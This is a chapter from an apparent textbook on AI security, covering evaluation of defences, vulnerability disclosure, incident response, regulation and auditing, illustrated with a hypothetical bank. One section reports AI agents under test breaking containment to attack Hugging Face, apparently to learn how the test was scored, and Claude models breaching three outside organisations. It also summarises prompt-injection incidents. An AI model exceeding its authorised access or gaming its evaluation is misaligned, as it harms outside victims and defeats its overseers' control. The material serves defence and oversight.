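Research on image classifiers made slow progress even on small, well-defined problems. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models pose harder problems, and that another decade of work may not produce meaningful progress.

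Attacks on image classifiers have a clear aim and, in most research, a limit on how much the attacker can change the image. Researchers who work on language models often want to prevent "harmful" answers, but people disagree about what is harmful, and the attacker can write anything. It is even unclear what counts as an attack, since a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence may succeed but learn nothing new.

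Without a limit on the input, researchers can't offer certificates like those from randomised smoothing. They also lack a reliable way to search for the worst attack, though that may be changing. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained because its latest models had reached the top scores on common tests. OpenAI calls the attacker strong, but outsiders will need to compare it with skilled human attackers.

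Defences for language models are harder to evaluate because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge. A defence that used the judge as its own filter would get a perfect score whatever its real quality. Suppliers also update their models without telling anyone, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

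Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the problems have become messier because the field now deals with real security instead of toy examples. Others think a combination of defences that makes attacks unlikely to succeed may be good enough, even without a guarantee.

The argument about definitions is stronger for harmful text than for prompt injection. In 39 of the contest's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A language model judged mainly whether the agent's final answer concealed the attack, a more subjective question. Calderbrook can likewise define an attack's success by what its agent does. Because the bank rents its model, it still has problems searching for attacks and repeating tests.

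Even a small test can prove that a flaw exists, because one verified successful attack is enough. Running the same attacks before and after a change shows whether the change helped against those attacks, provided the supplier hasn't altered the model in the meantime. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand the science work on narrow, formal problems, where they can measure progress.

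Calderbrook can apply the same idea by making claims that depend as little as possible on the model. Programmers can read and test, step by step, the ordinary code that determines whether an e-mail can open a second customer's record. But the bank can only estimate, by running attacks, how often an e-mail can make the first model choose the wrong request type, and it will have to repeat that test each time the supplier changes the model.

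## Handling reported flaws and security incidents

Testers miss some flaws, and outsiders find a few of these once a system is in use. Suppose a security researcher tells Calderbrook that forged identity cards usually get past its document checker when the applicant photographs them in a certain way. The bank has to check the claim, judge how serious the flaw is, reduce the harm and decide whom to tell. Software companies have procedures for this, and most of them also suit AI systems, but they were designed for flaws that engineers can reproduce at will and then patch.

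### From report to closure

A researcher who reports a flaw needs a contact address and a reply within a few days, but some organisations offer neither. Several participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe thought companies may prefer not to learn about flaws in their own AI because such flaws attract so much attention.

An engineer can often confirm a fault in ordinary software by seeing it once, but one forged card that fools the classifier is weak evidence that the researcher's method works, because the classifier already accepts some forgeries. The bank's staff could make 100 specimen cards in invented names, photograph 50 normally and 50 using the researcher's method, and count how many the classifier accepts in each group. If it accepts 15 of the normal photographs and 30 of the others, the method raises the acceptance rate by 30 percentage points (95% confidence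 interval about 11 to 49). Staff should keep a copy of the classifier they tested, since the next quarterly retraining will replace it.

Security teams usually rank reports with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a description of a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the formula for a flaw that affects only the system containing it is:

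- exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U
- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))
- score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

V describes the attacker's route to the system, K the complexity of the attack, P the privileges it requires and U whether a user has to do something first. C, I and A measure the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. Anyone can send the bank a photograph over the internet, so V, P and U take their highest value, 0.85.

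The other inputs are harder to choose. K is 0.77 if an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly and 0.44 if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A method that works on 60% of cards could be given either value. The harm to integrity might be rated low, because the classifier still works for honest applicants, or high, because its whole purpose is to reject forgeries.

| Harm to integrity | Score if complexity is low | Score if complexity is high |
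|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| High | 7.5 | 5.9 |

On the official scale, 3.7 is low severity, 5.3 and 5.9 are medium, and 7.5 is high. CVSS has no input for a success rate or for money lost to fraud. The bank can use the score to sort its queue, but it should estimate the loss separately. If 20 forgers a month use the method, six more will get past the classifier and cost the bank £6,000, at £1,000 per fraudulent account. A check against official registers that independently stops 95% of forgeries would reduce the loss to £300.

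The register check only mitigates the flaw. The bank can also retrain the classifier on the new examples, then repeat the test with the original cards and some new variations. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining rarely comes with a guarantee against introducing further flaws. An ordinary report closes when the patch is out, but the bank should keep this one open until it replaces the classifier or a senior manager accepts the risk. Until then, the report should record the remaining acceptance rate and the date of the next test.

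Repairs to the software around a model can be much faster, because the company doesn't have to wait for a model that ignores hostile instructions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) reports that a July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later. In another case, instructions hidden in company documents made a Google search product leak data, and Google later separated that product from its Gemini assistant for businesses.

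### CVE numbers

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a unique number, so that suppliers and customers know they are talking about the same one. It generally lets a product's owner decide what counts as a flaw in that product. Musser and colleagues point out that an AI system may not have one clear owner, because different organisations can own the base model and the fine-tuned version. A CVE entry would warn other users of the public model that Calderbrook fine-tuned if the flaw was already in that model, but it would help nobody outside the bank if the flaw came from the bank's own training.

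In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE entry that discussed a flaw in a machine learning model. It described how an attacker could use model extraction to get round a spam filter made by Proofpoint, an e-mail security company. The CVE programme now also covers prompt injection. For example, EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711 (Collard, 2026, *Beware the poisoned prompt*). MITRE's companion list of weakness types also has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427.

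CVE works best for a flaw in a particular product that the supplier can fix. It is less suited to a general weakness such as susceptibility to adversarial examples, which nearly every image classifier has and a new version is unlikely to remove. The number of CVE entries is therefore a poor guide to how many models are vulnerable.

### Secrecy when no patch exists

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the owner a limited time, often 90 days, to fix it before publication. The workshop participants disagreed about what to do when no patch is possible. One suggested that more secrecy might be better for society, because publication would help attackers exploit a flaw that the owner can't remove. Another thought users should know about a permanent weakness so they can protect themselves. On this view, even the usual short delay is harder to justify, because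 its main benefit is to encourage the owner to write a patch. The participants reached no consensus, although many opposed telling the public about every flaw.

The case for telling people about a flaw is stronger when they can act on the information. Calderbrook's customers can't do anything about forged cards, but other banks that use the same base model could add a register check. Calderbrook should privately warn those banks and the model's developer, then publish a general description without explaining how to take the photograph. Secrecy also becomes less useful over time, because someone else may find the same flaw. Ahmed and colleagues published their book-extraction results after 90 days, even though the method still worked on some systems.

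### Legal protection for researchers

The researcher took a legal risk by testing a bank's system without permission. Much of the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only to people who access a computer without authorisation. Someone who submits an odd photograph through the bank's ordinary app may not have done that. But one section prohibits causing damage without authorisation, and the act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A prosecutor could argue that this covers poisoning. Musser and colleagues preferred to let the courts settle such questions. They advised against new laws on attacking AI, partly because malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws.

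In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A company can protect researchers more dependably by publishing terms that authorise outside testing, as many already do for ordinary software. Calderbrook's terms should explicitly cover attacks on models and promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. The bank should also supply specimen cards, because a researcher who makes a convincing forgery could break laws unrelated to computers. It can't authorise attacks on the language model it rents, so researchers would need the supplier's permission for those.

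### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to have no internet connection. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible four days later, on 20 July, and then moved to contain them.

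On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites a different explanation, from MIT Technology Review, that the agents wanted solutions to problems they couldn't solve. The accounts agree on what the agents did, which is easier to establish from records than their motives.

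OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

The breach also led Anthropic to check its records. The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The cases went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), so they had gone undisclosed for up to three months.

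### What responders lack

NIST had begun to study such incidents before the breach. More than 400 people attended its workshop in May 2026. They found gaps in the usual guidance for responding to security incidents, NIST's Special Publication 800-61, last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). NIST summarised their conclusions in Internal Report 8621. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review describe them as follows.

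| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready. | Give agents only the access they need; hold drills; assess the risk before each series of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Place decoys that reveal an escaped agent; keep logs where agents can't change them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the activity. | Save the model's parameters and rejected actions; revoke credentials |
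| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Rebuild from trusted copies; replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Tell affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. | Share timelines and transcripts with victims; report near-misses too |

Detection is difficult because the usual monitoring of networks, computers and logins may not show prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Workshop participants wanted records of the model's reasoning as well, ExecutiveGov reports. Such records can be very large. BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, found that in four weeks coding agents responded to some 132,000 requests by asking to run about 1.28 million commands. Workshop participants also noted the conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the people mentioned in them,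 according to MeriTalk.

Containment usually starts with disconnecting the affected computer, but an agent may hold keys to several services, and the OpenAI case involved about 700 agents. Participants therefore proposed containing agents by withdrawing their permissions. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at AWS, advises companies to list every agent's credentials in advance and decide what they can isolate without stopping the business. Calderbrook could plan to cut its e-mail agent's access to records and have clerks answer the mail while the document checker keeps running. Without such a plan, the bank might shut down everything. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, sees this danger when responders can't tell how far an incident has spread.

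An organisation may depend on others for evidence about an incident. Calderbrook can save its agent's prompts and actions, but only the supplier can save the language model's parameters or say whether it changed them that week. Workshop participants called for contracts that require suppliers to report incidents and provide evidence. If an AI developer holds its own evidence and uses a model to analyse the logs, the practices recommend having people check the key facts and using a model from a different family, since a related model might share the same faults.

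Recovery is more complicated if the incident happened during training. Penalising a model only for the misbehaviour a monitor caught could teach it to avoid the monitor. The practices therefore call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. This is relevant to the Hugging Face case because, according to Lebanon24's summary, OpenAI's researchers attributed the agents' behaviour to training that had rewarded it. Operators should also patch or report any flaws the agents exploited. OpenAI said its agents had used a previously unknown flaw, which would need to be disclosed.

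The agencies ask operators to make any legally required reports first, then voluntarily share details with NIST and the NSA. Musser and colleagues had found no trusted forum for sharing such information in 2022. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST plans to update Special Publication 800-61, possibly with one part on cyber security incidents and another on misuse and malfunction, but it has set no deadline.

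### Why prompt injection falls outside the definition

The October practices concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies count obeying a hostile e-mail as an instructed action, so the theft of a customer's records by prompt injection is not a control incident. The same applies to a planted backdoor.

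The agencies were trying to distinguish incidents that an AI system causes from those that target it. SecurityWeek describes an earlier CISA exercise that dealt with incidents that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected to it. The distinction makes sense because the remedies differ. After a prompt injection, a company can block the sender and restrict what the agent may do with outside text. If no attacker was involved, the developer has to look for the cause in the model's training or the task it was given.

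The distinction is harder to make while an incident is under way. An article sponsored by BeyondTrust and summarised by Lebanon24 objects that responders often don't know an agent's intent, but do have its identity, permissions and record of actions. BeyondTrust sells identity-management products, but the objection seems right. Suppose Calderbrook gets an alert that its e-mail agent has tried to open a second customer's record. The cause could be a programming error, a hostile e-mail or the model's own behaviour. In each case, staff should immediately cut the agent's access and save the logs, then decide later which kind of incident it was.

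### Telling the victims

OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach of the Medicare portal, which the government agency Services Australia runs for the country's public health insurance scheme. The figure comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor. The 84 days are counted from the date of the breach, so they don't show how long OpenAI knew before it told anyone. By comparison, the FBI aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning its partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes, according to FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*. An operator should record when a breach happened, when it found out and when it told the victim, because better monitoring won't shorten a delay that came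 after detection.

The delay matters because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. A victim who hears on day 84 has six days to save the earliest evidence. The TechRadar article also mentions that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. By then, a 90-day log would have been overwritten.

Mitiga's co-founder argues that the October practices neglect victims like these. By his account, AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half affected an outside party. None of those outside organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. Yet the practices mainly address the companies that run such tests, and the monitoring they describe does not cover the credentials and access tokens that agents use to act on other people's systems. Under the practices, an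 operator also revokes only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel the rest.

His company stands to gain if more businesses buy monitoring, and his estimate of over 80 incidents is higher than the companies' disclosures support. The charge of neglect is also somewhat overstated, since under the eighth practice operators should notify victims and share transcripts with them, though compliance is voluntary. But he is right that the practices give victims little guidance on what to do before or after they are notified. ExecutiveGov reports that later phases of NIST's work may cover agents further.

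Victims of a leak can't always wait for the operator to act. In October 2026, OpenCode, which provides a hosted service for AI agents, told some users that keys to their accounts with other AI companies had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode couldn't cancel the keys, because only the account holder can do that, through the company that issued them.

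Calderbrook should therefore publish a contact address for incident warnings and have someone on duty at night who can revoke credentials. It should keep the logs of its login, e-mail and customer record systems for at least a year, in storage that its agents can't alter. If an AI company warned it of an intrusion four months afterwards, the bank could then still check what the intruder did inside its systems, which the AI company's records might not show.

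## The laws and standards that set the requirements

Calderbrook has chosen its own controls so far, but a law, a regulator or a customer's contract may require some of them. Whether a document binds the bank depends on where it operates, what it uses each system for, and whether it built the system or only uses it. Many documents titled "requirements" are voluntary. In a standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do before it can claim to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation doesn't have to make that claim unless a law or contract requires it.

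If Calderbrook is based in the UK and also opens accounts for people in Ireland, it has to consider EU law as well as UK law.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its main security duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who is creditworthy. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

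Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Calderbrook is the provider of its document checker even though it downloaded the base model. The checker probably isn't high-risk, because it looks for forged documents and doesn't assess creditworthiness. A similar model built by the bank to decide who gets a loan would be high-risk.

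Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout a high-risk system's life, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page explains. Article 15(5) deals with attacks on the learning. "Where appropriate", the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components
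- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, such as membership inference and model extraction
- flaws in the model

The list doesn't mention prompt injection, though the article's general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs probably covers it. The word "appropriate" leaves a lot to judgement. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and under Article 13 the instructions must also describe the level of cyber security the provider has tested. Neither article sets a unit for measuring security or a minimum level.

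Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025. If Calderbrook rents such a model, the duties fall on the supplier, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that the bank's e-mail agent is secure.

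### The standard behind Article 15

The EU usually leaves technical detail to standards bodies. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The cyber security standard for Article 15 is still a draft, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (May 2026). Its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard.

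The German standards body DIN took public comments on the draft until 15 July 2026. European standards normally need a formal vote after this stage, but CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible, decided to let some AI Act standards skip it if the comment stage goes well. Skipping the vote saves time, but comments on the standard would then have to wait for its next edition, so a weak requirement could stay in the first.

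The draft is more detailed than the Act. It groups the measures against each kind of attack under the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". It also covers prompt injection, testing, what testers assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. A provider that can't reasonably use a particular technique may use another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against every attack, which is consistent with the evidence on classifiers and language models.

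Until the standard is final, providers can use guides such as the one from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, but these have no legal force.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that April. ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" under the 13 headings. A full European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in December and also draws on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

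ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline doesn't oblige companies to follow the standard, and following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of conformity that a standard cited for the AI Act would. The catalogue entry from EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard.

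Some provisions are easy to check. For example, organisations must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and developers must release cryptographic hashes for model components they share. System operators and developers must grant an AI system only the permissions it needs, which is the most useful rule for Calderbrook's e-mail agent.

Other provisions are too broad to check. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard doesn't specify which attacks or how often the system may fail. No image classifier described so far could meet this requirement if it were read literally. A later provision acknowledges that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place, so an assessor would have to read the requirement less strictly. ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, on assessing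 conformance.

Calderbrook still has binding security duties in the UK because general law applies to AI. Data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, which includes the 400,000 identity documents in the training set and the customer records the agent opens.

### NIST's two projects

US federal agencies choose security controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. A control overlay selects controls from it for a particular purpose and explains how to apply them. NIST is writing overlays for several uses of AI, including fine-tuned predictive models like the document checker and agents like the one that answers the bank's e-mail.

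NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. It planned to publish a full draft by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October to add the new name, but the page lists nothing later than the outline, so the project appears to be behind schedule. NIST says companies may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

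The other project applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), ranks security outcomes from 1 to 3 by priority. Keeping an inventory of data and its origins has priority 1 for anyone securing an AI system. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the draft gives no specific instructions for achieving these outcomes. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and its page for the renamed *Cyber SI Profile* gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

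### State audit measures and the White House accord

Three state measures concern audits of AI. Illinois SB 315 deals with compulsory audits. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to join a public register before carrying out audits that state law requires. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection if they were sued over harm.

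Many bills never become law, and those that do often change first, so a press summary of an early version can be wrong about a bill's status, starting date and scope. A company should look up the bill's number on the legislature's website, check whether the governor has signed it, and read the final text to see when it takes effect and which developers it covers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). If Calderbrook's supplier is one of the six companies, the bank could ask for the external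 auditor's findings and write a right to receive them into the contract.

### International standards

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and an outside body can certify a company against it. Companies often mention the standard in sales material, but a certificate shows that a company has a management system, not that any of its models resists attack.

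ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, is closer to the subject. It was still a draft in May 2026, when prEN 18282 adopted its definition of data poisoning.

For Calderbrook, the position is as follows.

| Document | Does it bind Calderbrook? | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Probably not for the present two systems | Using AI to decide who gets a loan in Ireland, from December 2027 |
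| AI Act, Article 55 | No, though it may bind the supplier | Developing a very large model itself |
| UK data protection law | Yes | Nothing, while it holds personal data |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No | A contract that requires either |
| NIST overlays and profile | No | A contract, for example with a US agency |
| State audit measures | Unlikely | A final text that covers banks using AI in that state |
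| White House accord | No | Nothing, since it can't be enforced |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | A customer who insists on a certificate |

### What counts as evidence against poisoning

All the documents mention data poisoning, so their treatment of it shows how much they differ in precision. The next table compares the ETSI standard, NIST's January outline and the draft European standard.

| | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST overlay outline | prEN 18282 (draft) |
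|---|---|---|---|
| Records | How the developer obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it; at least the source and date of each item | Provenance is on a list of controls that NIST may add | Documentation of threats, risks, measures and tests |
| Monitoring | Operators should analyse logs for changes that poisoning might cause | Automated tools identify attempts at poisoning and alert staff | Measures to detect poisoning and respond to it |
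| Testing | A security assessment before release, with no specific test for poisoning | Quality metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks | A separate clause on testing resistance to poisoning |
| Pass mark | None | The organisation sets its own | A clause on acceptance criteria |

The records that ETSI's standard calls for are mainly useful after somebody discovers poisoned data, which, according to the standard, is likely to happen after training, "if at all". Suppose a developer trains a language model on web text that includes 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to poison a model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The records would contain the correct address and date for all 250, and nothing in them would distinguish these documents from clean ones. If someone later reported one of the websites, the developer could use the records to check whether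 its text was in the training data.

Megas and colleagues treat modified data as a possible sign of poisoning, which hashes can reveal unless the poison was there from the start.

Calderbrook could also test its checks by adding 100 forged applications, all carrying the same secret mark and labelled "genuine", to a copy of its training data. Staff would run the usual checks, train a trial classifier on the applications that passed, and show it new forgeries with the same mark. If the checks removed 60 of the 100 and the trial classifier still accepted 45 of 50 marked forgeries, the bank would know that its checks were too weak. A good result would apply only to poison of that kind and quantity, but it would still be better evidence of resistance than a complete set of records.

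### Process and measured security

A fair criticism of these requirements is that most concern procedures and barely address how secure the resulting system is. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no check on whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests, so a provider whose system failed every test could truthfully answer yes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) also finds shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and discusses the benchmarks and measurement methods that the Act still needs.

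Under the AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, question whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI. They argue that because the Act relies on older product laws, it classifies systems by risk without properly considering the risks specific to AI.

Nobody has agreed on a threshold that the law could use, partly because committees are slow but also because attack success rates are hard to compare. If a law required a rate below 5%, a company could often pass by choosing an easy test. CAISI's hijacking tests gave 11% with existing attacks and 81% with attacks written for the same agent. The same rate would also mean different losses for different systems. If 5% of forgeries get past Calderbrook's document checker, the bank loses £1,000 on each of them. With the original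 agent, a single successful hostile e-mail could have reached every customer's record, so at a 5% success rate the bank would soon lose all its customer records.

However, the lack of an agreed threshold is a weak reason not to require measurement. The AI Act already requires providers to declare accuracy without setting a minimum. The final version of prEN 18282 could similarly require them to report the attack success rate, the number of attempts, what the attacker knew and whether the attacks were written for that system. Buyers could then compare products, and regulators could later use the data to set minimums for particular uses. The cost would fall hardest on small providers, because adaptive tests need skilled people.

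Procedures are also enough evidence for some claims. For example, an assessor can read the code that limits the e-mail agent's access to records, or confirm that a server rejects an unsigned model file, without needing a success rate.

For the rest, NIST's outline offers the most practical approach available now. It says models are not expected to be deployed unless they meet "organization-defined quality metrics". An organisation could set itself easy pass marks, so Calderbrook should write its own down before testing and have someone outside the project approve them. For the e-mail agent, the pass mark could be the earlier limit of one successful attack in 730. The contract with the model's supplier should guarantee notice of a new version and access to the old one until the bank has repeated the test.

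## Auditing a system and stating what the evidence supports

Calderbrook now has a pass mark of one successful attack in 730 for its e-mail agent, and testers who can measure the agent against it. The bank's directors or its insurer may still want someone outside the bank to check the work. A report can look sound despite a mistake at any step of the audit, but a careful reader can often spot the mistake.

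| Step | What goes wrong | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor examines only the best-behaved system | The exact versions examined, and a list of what the auditor left out |
| Criteria | The company picks them, or someone picks them after seeing the results | A pass mark with a date before the tests |
| Independence | The auditor needs the company's money or goodwill | The fee, any other business between the two, and who chose the auditor |
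| Access | The auditor could only send queries | What the auditor asked for and didn't get |
| Evidence | The auditor relied on statements from staff | The source of each finding |
| Tests | The testers used old or easy attacks | The number of attempts, and whether anyone wrote attacks for this system |
| Findings | The company removed awkward details | Marked redactions, and the auditor's view of how much they matter |
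| Re-audit | People rely on the report after the system has changed | An expiry date, and the changes that end its validity sooner |

### Scope and criteria

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of "frontier" developers, whose models are at most about a year behind the best available. They warn against judging a whole organisation by an audit of one part. For example, an auditor could correctly report that Calderbrook's live agent opens one record per message, yet miss a test copy that can still open every record. Two components that are each safe can also be unsafe when combined.

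CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. An auditor who examined only the software or only the model would probably have called both flaws harmless.

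Almost any system can pass an audit if the auditor decides how to count successes after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors themselves choose the measurements and register them before testing starts. There are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier developers, so audits of two similar companies may not be comparable.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may be lenient to keep the work. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

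Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing to support two smaller reforms. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results, and publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays. Some professions treat an auditor as too dependent if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that charged one AI developer $1 million a year would need total fees of about $7 million to $10 million to stay within those limits, which may be impractical while there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. A fee that doesn't depend on the result doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor may still hope for more work.

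Auditors who don't charge for evaluations can still depend on a developer. METR, which investigated the breach of Hugging Face, doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and free use of their models, both of which a developer could withdraw.

Calderbrook can reduce the problem by having its board's audit committee, rather than the team that built the agent, choose the auditor. Agreeing in advance on a fixed fee for three years would also make the auditor less afraid of losing next year's contract.

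### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes auditors' access in the same terms as attackers' knowledge, from black-box (queries only) through grey-box to white-box. White-box access also lets auditors train the model further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to information around the model, such as source code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff, who may know that their colleagues ignore a written procedure.

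Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't learn enough from queries alone. Auditors can't try every input, so a clean result may only mean that they didn't think of one that causes a failure. If a filter blocks a hostile prompt, they can't tell how the model behind it would have responded. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for attacks. They can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether it regains dangerous abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

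The argument about attacks is stronger for image classifiers than for language models, because human contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues broke language models' defences just by sending prompts. For an agent like Calderbrook's, which relies on ordinary software to limit what it can do, the code and documents are probably more useful to an auditor than the model's parameters.

Queries show how a system would behave in use, whatever technology is inside it, and carry fewer risks than deeper access, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it disagrees only slightly with Casper and colleagues. Google went much further when it lobbied the EU on the AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance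 than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

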